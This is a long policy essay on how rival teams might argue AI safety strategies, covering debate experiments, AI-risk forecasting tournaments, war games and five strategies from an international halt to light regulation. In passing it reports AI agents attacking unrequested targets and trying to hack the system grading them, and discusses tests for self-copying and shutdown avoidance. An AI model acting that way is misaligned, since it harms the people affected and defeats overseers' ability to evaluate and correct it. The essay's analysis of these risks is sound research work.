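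In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on disputed claims about Covid-19 and climate change, on which the human judges already had opinions. Judges were about 10% more accurate after a debate between two AI advisers than after hearing from one. On the Covid-19 claims, judges with mainstream beliefs gained about 15%, but sceptical judges, who started out misjudging more of the claims, gained only about 5%. Debate may likewise be less help to a sponsor who already strongly favours one strategy, even when that sponsor most needs to reconsider.

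Debaters can also become more overconfident as they argue. Pradyumna Prasad and Minh Nhat Nguyen found in 2025 that language models' average confidence that they would win a debate rose from 73% at the start to 83% at the end. Two opponents cannot both be that likely to win, so a judge would have learned little from either one's confidence.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed factual questions with language models that argued for either a true or a false answer. When people were unsure of the answer, the false arguments persuaded them as well as the true ones did. The false arguments were relatively less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. True claims also had less of an advantage when a model argued for them than when a human did, and the researchers suggest that the advantage may shrink as models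 become more persuasive.

The experiment weakens the hope that judges can tell true arguments from false ones, but it does not show that debate fails, because those people heard only one side. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judge also had an opponent's rebuttals and could check quotations. Better persuaders probably help a judge only when such checks are available, which is close to the economic models' prediction.

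### From laboratories to senior officials

Officials in a competing-team review would be older and more expert than most of these participants, and would work on their case for weeks instead of minutes. There is little reason to think the extra time would protect them from believing their own case. Spamann describes a study by Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin of moot court competitions at four American law schools, where students typically spent more than 30 hours over several weeks on their side of a case. These students were about as biased as Spamann's own students after less than an hour.

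Professional experience doesn't protect much against this bias either. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, in which teachers' unions and school boards showed a similar bias about what was fair. Autor notes that this evidence is weaker than an experiment, because negotiators may say things for tactical reasons. Real lawyers' predictions also lean towards their clients, but lawyers partly choose whom they represent. Solarium has the same problem. Its teams still disagreed after six weeks, and nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from their roles and how much from the convictions the organisers had picked them for.

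The more serious difference is that an official who recommends a long-term strategy may never get feedback on it. Debaters get a score after every round, and they still persuade themselves that their assigned side is right. Babcock and colleagues thought that litigants would notice their bias only after losing repeatedly at trial, and that even then they might blame the judges.

The benefits to the judge are harder to extend to strategy reviews. Experimenters could measure accuracy because the questions about the story had correct answers. Some claims in a strategy review also have answers that can be checked, such as whether a treaty permits a certain inspection or what a laboratory's tests found, and opposed teams will probably help the judge with these. For a forecast about technology that does not yet exist, the judge has no text to check, and the experiments give much less reason to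 expect opposed teams to help. The management studies included open-ended plans, but they measured success mostly by the opinions of other judges, who could share the participants' mistakes.

I would therefore expect the harm to advocates' objectivity to carry over more reliably than the help to judges.

### Believers or assigned advocates?

A sponsor has to decide whether to fill each team with people who already believe in its strategy. Believers tend to argue better. The debaters who already agreed with their assigned side scored higher, and people thought harder after hearing Nemeth's sincere dissenters than after hearing role-players say the same words. Believers also usually know the strategy's details and have thought about the common objections.

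But believers are already committed to their strategy. Some have built careers on it and may be slow to report that it requires more resources than they expected or depends on a false assumption. Team B showed the risk of a sponsor picking believers for only one side. Even with believers on every side, the judge may hear several confident cases and few admissions of doubt.

Assigned advocates may avoid this problem, but they create two others. First, they may be half-hearted. An official who thinks a strategy is reckless can unintentionally write a weak version of it, and the judge will then reject something that its real supporters would never have proposed. Second, advocates who work hard at the case may well persuade themselves, and the sponsor then loses the neutrality that was the reason for choosing them.

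Schwardmann and colleagues' results suggest that people assigned to argue a side do not stay neutral. On two of the three measures, after fifteen minutes of preparation, the gap between debaters assigned to opposite sides was larger than the gap predicted by their political attitudes. Few of the debaters had built careers on the subjects they debated, though, so an expert with a long public record is probably harder to sway.

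Assigning people to teams can also create disagreements that outlast the review. Some members will return to their departments with a conviction they acquired because they were assigned to argue for it, whereas believers already held their views before the review.

On balance, the evidence favours using advocates who believe in the strategy they argue for, provided that every serious strategy has such advocates and none of them acts as judge. Chanin and Simko proposed a different compromise, in which each side prepares its own plan and then presents the other side's. They had not tested it, and it could produce the half-hearted advocacy that sponsors want to avoid. It might work better as an exercise after each team has made its own full case.

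The lawsuit experiments suggest two easy precautions, whichever kind of advocate the sponsor chooses. Members can write down their estimates of the main facts before they learn which strategy they will defend, so that the judge has a record the role could not have affected. For believers, this record will show only what they thought at the start, but the judge can still use it to detect later drift. Each team can also list the main weaknesses of its own strategy, which reduced the bias in the experiments when a warning did not.

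## Organised disagreement about AI risk

No government or AI company seems to have publicly assigned rival teams to defend different AI safety strategies. But *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, by researchers at the American policy institute RAND, argues that policymakers should "assess and debate the merits of competing AI strategies" because nobody can know how AI will develop.

Two kinds of exercise come closest to competing-team strategy reviews. In some, people who were worried about AI and people who were not debated their estimates of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. In others, people acted out an AI crisis or discussed possible futures. None ended with a judge choosing between strategies that separate teams had defended.

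### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a global catastrophe of some kind by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster's figures were 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. According to a later summary by the institute, experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and superforecasters put it at about 2%.

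The organisers wanted participants to persuade one another. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so the organisers paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what others would forecast. After four months of discussion, few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active.

Some participants blamed the format. They argued mostly in written comments, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details in the meantime. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, which left many of the arguments with nobody to defend them.

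Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a less flattering explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. People may look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they can't be proved wrong for decades. The study found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This is fairly weak support, because someone who sincerely thought the danger lay decades away would make the same forecasts. The strongest believers also overestimated how worried other people were, which is harder to explain by a sincere belief that the danger is distant.

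The estimates may depend on how the question is worded. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested this on them.

### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

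In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people and a different aim. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would settle their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, forecasting and online discussion, this time with video calls.

Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, while the worried participants were all experts. The organisers found the worried group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community, where AI risk is a major cause. A sponsor of a strategy review might well recruit committed advocates this way, but these eleven people aren't a representative sample of AI experts.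 The typical sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the typical worried participant for 31.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The median sceptic started at 0.10% and finished at 0.12%. The median worried participant went from 25% to 20%, but the arguments may have contributed little to this drop. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

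The two sides stayed far apart even though each could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Neither group changed its long-term estimates in the two studies covered by a 2025 journal article, according to the abstract on *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*, the Wharton School faculty page of a psychologist who worked on the project.

### Why the cruxes closed so little of the gap

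The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the main issue. They focused on questions that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system had abilities such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics were not persuaded by theoretical arguments about AI risk, but said that a real demonstration would shift their view. The worried participants said they would be somewhat less worried if years of progress passed without one.

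Even so, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. An invented example shows why the answer to a good question can narrow the gap so little.

| | Chance that testers find the ability | Risk estimate now | Estimate if they find it | Estimate if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
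| Worried expert | 60% | 20% | 26% | 11% |
| Sceptic | 30% | 1% | 2.4% | 0.4% |

The gap is now 19 points. If testers found the ability, it would widen to 23.6 because the worried expert would move further than the sceptic. If they didn't, it would shrink to 10.6. If the true chance of the finding is 45%, midway between the two predictions, the average gap afterwards will be about 16.5 points.

Now suppose both people had correctly put the chance of the finding at 45%. Neither could then expect their own risk estimate to rise or fall on average, since otherwise they should change it today. As long as the worried expert remained the more worried of the two, the gap between their estimates would stay the same on average, however strongly they reacted to the news. So a question can be expected to close a gap only if the two sides assign different probabilities to its answers. The most and least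 worried forecasters in the 2022 tournament largely agreed on 45 short-term indicators, which left few such questions.

A question can still matter a great deal to one person. For at least half of the participants in each group, at least one question was at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. In the institute's example of such a question, a worried participant starts with a 25% estimate of the catastrophe's probability and sees a 20% chance of good news. The good news would lower the estimate to about 6%, and its absence would raise it to about 30%.

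But the two groups mostly cared about different questions. The worried participants' best cruxes were about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power. Research that answered one group's doubts would often not change the other group's views. AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its abilities, which take up much of the public argument, were weak cruxes for both groups.

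One of the strongest cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this was probably because trusted colleagues would change their minds in response to important new information, though people may also just follow their friends. Either way, a sponsor who hears the same estimate from five members of one circle has probably learned less than they would from five independent estimates.

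The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance of AI causing a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the median worried participant saw a 40% chance. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

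This description of the dispute is more useful for choosing a strategy than the comparison of 20% with 0.12%. If the sceptics are right, governments may have centuries to learn how to control AI, and a costly halt now would be hard to justify. But governments have only about two decades if the worried participants are right, and waiting for conclusive evidence could use up most of that time. The institute traced part of the difference to general outlook. Sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. No test due by 2030 was likely to show which starting point was better.

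### How the short-term forecasts fared

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, including several about AI. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had assigned to the progress that took place. The first three rows cover standard tests for language models.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
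|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This counts somewhat against the superforecasters, who made up most of the sceptics in 2023. It is weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because all four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models.

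On the full set of questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts in each field had expected faster change than the superforecasters, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

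Short-term accuracy has not so far helped to show whose long-term estimates to trust, though the institute had hoped it would. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried about 2100 as the least accurate. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that continued existing trends. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median did not clearly beat that rule either.

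The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. They include whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at almost any mental task, exists by then. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Most of the cruxes from 2023 also resolve that year, too late to inform any strategy chosen earlier. The risk estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Participants made them in 2022 and 2023, before most of the progress that surprised them, and some would presumably give different numbers today.

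### Playing a country or a company

The best-documented AI war game is *Intelligence Rising*, which researchers in Oxford and Cambridge developed from 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. In the standard form of the game, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", a chart of which AI advances depend on which others. Teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and a facilitator then works out the results. Scores for budget and for soft, hard and cyber power limit what each team can do.

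Three senior facilitators drew the conclusions by reflecting on the games, with help from a specialist in drawing out expert judgements. In the 2024 preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve recurring patterns. Companies usually raced one another, and stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Players stole one another's AI models or methods in game after game. Countries and companies tended to form national blocs, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful system. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between competitors, which usually happened only when a government imposed it.

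This account of a race is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how a real one would go. The designers built the game around a race to advanced AI, partly to make players aware of its dangers, so it isn't surprising that players raced and found it dangerous. The game is mainly for teaching, and the facilitators were recalling patterns in games they had helped to design. They also noticed that even American players struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties, so players' portrayals of Chinese leaders should be treated with some caution.

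Playing an actor in a game differs from defending a strategy, since a player may make a reckless move because the real actor might. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, for example, describes a simulated 2026 in which two teams race for AGI because each believes that getting there first will bring unimaginable power and riches. That belief is part of the role in a game, but a team that wanted to race in a competing-team review would have to defend the belief against people who thought it was false.

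The game's facilitators became more willing to accept China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. This is a strategy recommendation, or close to one, and it might be right. But no team had the job of arguing that the agreement would fail, or of comparing it with an effort to keep an American lead.

RAND has run an exercise that is closer to a strategy review. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of "Day After AGI", an exercise about an imagined AI crisis that threatens American security. RAND modelled it on a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the president's most senior security advisers. Participants discuss courses of action that their staffs have prepared, then recommend what the president should do. They are answering a strategy question on behalf of one government,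 but they do it as a committee, and no option has a committed advocate. The crisis also probably draws their attention to the immediate response more than to a plan for the following years.

Games are still useful for estimating how other people will react, which is one of the things a strategy depends on. A team that proposes a treaty can learn from watching experienced players look for ways to cheat on it.

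### Five scenarios in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop on AI and national security. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* that about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives attended. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

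The organisers had built five scenarios for 2030 from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. In the mildest, AI stalls near its current level. In the next, AI is more advanced and mostly controllable, but society becomes vulnerable by depending on it. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Several rivals control it in one scenario, a single actor does in another, and nobody does in the third.

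The report pairs each scenario with a response. If AI progress stalls, for instance, governments should promote AI adoption and strengthen cyber defences. If superintelligence can't be controlled, they should cooperate to prevent anyone from building it. This is a sensible way to prepare officials for futures they might otherwise ignore, but it doesn't address the hardest part of the choice, which is that a government has to choose a strategy before it knows which scenario it is in. To prevent superintelligence, governments would have to act while the evidence may still be consistent with a stall.

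Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that no one develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. They also want governments to promote the adoption of reliable AI and limit its use in critical areas. These aims are compatible, but they compete for money and political support, and the participants did not have to rank them. The final text also did not necessarily represent all their views. A day of discussion on these terms can raise awareness among officials, but it does not require anyone to endorse a strategy under their own name and defend its drawbacks.

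### An open contest for plans

A contest is another way to find alternatives, because anyone can enter and the sponsor doesn't have to think of every strategy in advance. A proposed contest for AGI safety plans would have given entrants three months to explain how the world could handle advanced AI if it arrived within two to four years. They would have had to cover the technical and political difficulties and identify their plans' weakest points. The smallest version would have cost $50,000–75,000. The proposal had raised no money when it appeared, and the contest doesn't seem to have taken place.

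Contests may work for narrower problems. An earlier contest, on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, paid out $275,000, and its hosts received counterarguments they had missed in hundreds of hours of their own work. But experts can often see why a technical proposal fails just by reading it, whereas a national strategy depends on budgets, secret intelligence and what other governments will accept, which most entrants would know little about. The organisers also intended to combine the best parts of the winning plans, which could make the result as vague as the cyber commission's merged strategy.

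A contest would be more useful at an earlier stage, to look for missing strategies. The sponsor could then give the serious ones to teams with the staff and access to develop them. Solarium's organisers never assigned a team to argue for détente. If secrecy had allowed an open call in 1953, someone would probably have made the case for it.

### Agreement, cruxes or plans?

The forecasting projects are discouraging about the chance that opponents will reach agreement on AI through argument. But a decision maker can choose without that agreement, as Eisenhower did when his teams continued to disagree. The institute measured changes of mind among people who had already taken sides, and it had no undecided judge whose understanding it could test before and after. The projects therefore don't show whether eight weeks of good argument would have helped an official who had to choose.

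Cruxes are more useful if they bear on the choice of strategy. The institute looked for questions that would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe, but a changed estimate need not change the decision. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy, because both were far too high. A government that agreed would gain little from a narrower estimate. It would gain more from learning whether rival countries would observe a halt, or whether safety researchers would make good use of the extra time, even if the answers hardly changed anyone's overall estimate of the risk.

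Adversarial collaboration can work well when the two sides can run a test. In a 2025 study, Calvin Isch, Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. The most common result was a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner, and the scholars reported little serious personal conflict. All of them had completed their projects, so the study leaves out any collaborations that broke down. They could also design a study and see the result, whereas the AI forecasters had to wait until 2030. In a strategy review, this method would suit factual disputes, such as whether inspectors could detect a secret training run, better than the choice between strategies.

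The decision maker also needs plans detailed enough to carry out, and these exercises offer the least evidence about how to produce them. The forecasters weren't asked for plans, and the players and workshop participants had only hours or a day, too little time to work out what a strategy would cost or which laws it would need. The Solarium teams needed about six weeks for that, with access to the government's files.

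## The AI safety strategies that rival teams would defend

By late 2026, a sponsor recruiting teams could draw on published arguments for at least five strategies: an international halt, paced development under binding law, deterrence by threat of sabotage, a national or allied lead in AI, and light regulation of private companies. The halt already has a draft treaty, but the last two strategies exist mostly as government policy and general arguments, so their teams would have much more to write.

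### An international halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, have written the most detailed plan. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable until people know how to make superintelligence safe.

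The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using it, but nobody could train a new model on that scale. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips, and intelligence agencies would search for hidden ones. If a country openly defied the coalition, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting that country's AI project.

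Scher and colleagues assume that developers will not solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. They would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. That could take decades. The biggest drawback is probably missing the benefits of more capable AI in that time, though they also admit that the United States would give up its lead and that governments could abuse their new powers.

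AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a shorter delay, in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A team defending a halt would have to decide whether it should end on a set date or when some condition is met, because a government might accept ten years but refuse an open-ended commitment.

The most serious technical objection is that training a model to a given level of ability takes less computation each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run small enough to escape monitoring could produce a model as capable as a run at the upper limit produces today. They reply that the coalition must also restrict research on better training methods, and that this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands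 of people have the skills to do that research.

This reply depends on people doing the research. If AI systems can do much of it, inspectors would have to check what existing models are working on as well as watch the researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that this would require more invasive controls, which is one of their reasons for wanting to stop early.

### Paced development under binding law

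Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

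In November he outlined a law to bring this about. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on the essay, explains how they would work. Companies would have to assess the risks of each frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models) when they started training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and other evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. The government could block training runs as well as releases, and an agency would hold back models that crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. The fifth principle would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, by making companies wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next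 one.

Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), but Anthropic adopted only 14 days. It also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

The drawback of this strategy is that the world still runs some risk of catastrophe in exchange for the benefits of AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the risk would remain far too high. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is no substitute for stopping the car.

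Häggström imagines six more generations of models after self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, the lower end of the year or two that Amodei wanted. These totals overstate the delay, since researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step. He considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. The gap between 14 days and 60 is also a good argument for a law, since even a company that wants to wait longer may not do so while its competitors carry on. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more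 than a few months apart.

A team defending this strategy would have to say who sets the thresholds and how high. Anthropic's draft bill would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Those figures are low for a catastrophe, so the team would find it harder to say what evidence would show in advance that a model could do that much harm.

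### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect fear of sabotage to restrain rival states. They argue that if one country races towards superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. The rivals will therefore try to disable the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run at first and, in the extreme case, by attacking data centres. Since every government can foresee this, the threat should deter them all from trying to seize a decisive advantage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They would combine it with controls that keep advanced chips away from terrorists and with investment in domestic chip-making.

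The strategy works only if states can detect a dangerous project in time and damage it badly enough to matter. Its greatest danger is that a state could misread a rival's progress and start a war.

RAND analyst Mazarr doubts both assumptions in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point to attack, so each side would watch the other with growing paranoia. And a country that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent the strike.

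Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this. They want governments to agree on clear steps of escalation, make data centres more transparent and build them far from cities. They also think sabotage is fairly easy, since a covert cyberattack can spoil a training run without destroying any buildings. This answers the point about hundreds of targets better than the point about timing. A rival can repeat a spoiled run, so sabotage mild enough to avoid a war may not deter anyone.

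### A national or allied lead

Under this strategy, the United States, alone or with allies, would stay far enough ahead to set the terms on which the world gets powerful AI. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay opposing the idea, quotes Amodei's description of an "entente" of democracies that gains "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" by securing its supply chain. Export controls on advanced chips would slow rivals while the leading countries invested in their own companies.

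The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists steps for preserving American advantages. RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* describes these as short- and medium-term steps and says a comprehensive national strategy has received relatively little attention. A team would therefore have to explain what the country should do with its lead. The country could use the lead as time for safety work, bargain with it for an agreement, or keep it indefinitely.

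The main assumption is that the leader can control what it builds. *The Hopium Wars* disputes this, arguing that if the United States and China race to AGI, the only winners will be machines. Racing also gives rivals a reason to speed up or, if Hendrycks and colleagues are right, to attack. Even if the technology works, the greatest danger could be the concentration of power in the winning country.

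A defender can reply that only a leader can slow down without falling behind. In his September essay, Amodei still wanted the United States to keep its export controls, but also to seek coordination with China, and he argued that coordinated pacing need not end America's lead. This is a reasonable answer if the lead is months long and the leader has agreed in advance to use it to slow down. If several American companies are within weeks of one another, the country may have a lead even though no company feels able to slow down.

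### Light regulation of private development

Supporters of light regulation would leave most safety decisions to AI companies. *Radical Optionality* describes deferring to market forces as a common response to uncertainty about what to regulate. Governments could still punish harm after it occurred and ask companies to test their models voluntarily, but companies would not need government approval for training runs. The strategy assumes that dangers will appear gradually enough for companies, customers and courts to correct them.

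Amodei gives the best account of how this might work, though he wants more than this. Anthropic recruits people who admire one of its safety practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was their reason. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks people underestimate it.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in an essay published on the same day as Amodei's. They said these limits should rise only as safeguards are shown to work. Parekh notes that they named no government role and no waiting period. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models in September.

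These examples show that companies will sometimes slow down without a law. But courts and customers act after harm has happened, so the strategy's greatest risk is that the first serious warning could be an irreversible catastrophe. A careful company also can't make a careless one follow its example. A defender could answer that governments know less about the technology than developers do, and that a bad rule written early may last for decades. These points support regulating cautiously more than they support leaving catastrophic risks to the market.

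### Facts on which the strategies disagree

Much of the choice depends on four estimate questions, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on all of them.

| Question | How the strategies differ | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is alignment? | Halt: too hard to solve in time. Pacing: an extra year or two would help greatly. Lead: the leader can manage it. Light regulation: companies can correct problems as they appear. | AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei treats this as a warning for the whole industry. |
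| How fast will AI research speed up? | Halt and pacing: perhaps too fast to control. Deterrence: fast enough for one state to dominate. Light regulation: slowly enough to adapt. | METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, as The Straits Times reported. |
| Can anyone verify an agreement? | Halt: yes, by tracking chips and researchers. Pacing: yes inside companies, with more difficulty between countries. Lead: not well enough to rely on. | Outside evaluators have begun work inside Anthropic. Scher and colleagues say that remote checks on chips are at an early stage. |
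| How would rivals respond? | Halt: they would join once they understood the danger. Deterrence: they would hold back for fear of sabotage. Lead: they would race anyway. | Washington and Beijing have set up a hotline for AI incidents. Mazarr finds little sign that Chinese experts expect a sudden, decisive disadvantage. |

The agents' attacks in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face show that serious misalignment already happens, but not how hard it is to fix. Scher and colleagues could cite the attacks as proof that developers are not in control, while Amodei also sees such failures as something to learn from. Researchers could better judge the difficulty by testing whether a fix for one model still works on the next, more capable one. Companies could collect that evidence within months.

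METR's finding on speed weakens the case for light regulation and for any plan that counts on many years to prepare. But work that goes twice as fast isn't necessarily out of control. It matters more whether the speedup keeps growing with each new model. Amodei says that models cannot yet build their successors without human help but might soon be able to. Mazarr, by contrast, expects superintelligence to come through a thousand incremental steps and to arrive unevenly across fields, so there would be no single moment when one country could dominate.

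Verification has the least direct evidence. An evaluator invited by a company can confirm that the company keeps its promises, but this is weak evidence about whether inspectors could find a project that a hostile government was trying to hide. Trials of chip inspections between friendly countries would be a start, though a poor substitute for trials between hostile ones.

How rivals behave depends partly on what they believe about alignment. In a model of the race built by RAND researchers, countries have reason to accelerate until someone designs ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, included cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment in a model of the race and found that these could create conditions for cooperation. Both results follow from assumed incentives and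 don't show what Chinese leaders believe. But they suggest that good evidence about alignment could change how rivals behave as well as what the sponsor prefers.

### Disagreements of value

A government that knew the answer to all four questions would still have to decide how much delay to accept. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Suppose two ministers agree that a ten-year halt would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 2% and delay those cures by ten years. More evidence about AI would not settle whether to halt if one minister gives most weight to people who are ill now and the other to everyone who might live later.

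Teams may also disagree about power. Scher and colleagues think the present course could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence, whereas under a halt governments would track chips and monitor researchers. Teams can investigate which of these is more likely to end in tyranny, but their research can't determine how much surveillance a free country should accept to make catastrophe less likely.

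Another disagreement is over whose interests count. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) describes leaders as torn between a duty to protect their own citizens and a duty to prevent grave harm to anyone. Cibralic argues that leaders should first rule out strategies that carry too much catastrophic and irreversible risk, and may favour their own citizens only when choosing among the rest. A judge who accepted this would reject a risky race for national advantage even if the country had a good chance of winning, while a judge who thinks a president's first duty is to Americans might accept it.

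### Does anyone have to choose now?

Some RAND researchers question whether a government must pick one of these strategies. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt, preparing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and keeping as many long-term options open as possible, rather than trying to win the race or restrict it. Mazarr's alternative to sabotage is similar. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each invests in intelligence gathering, its own AI and the resilience of its society.

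Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for what the opposing camps could share. They name two prerequisites for a good outcome: a way for people and AI to coexist that leaves humans with meaningful agency, and enough stability among rival powers to build it. According to Yuan (2026), in an introduction to a Chinese translation published under the same title, they also think the United States and China share an interest in avoiding futures that take away their capacity for self-determination.

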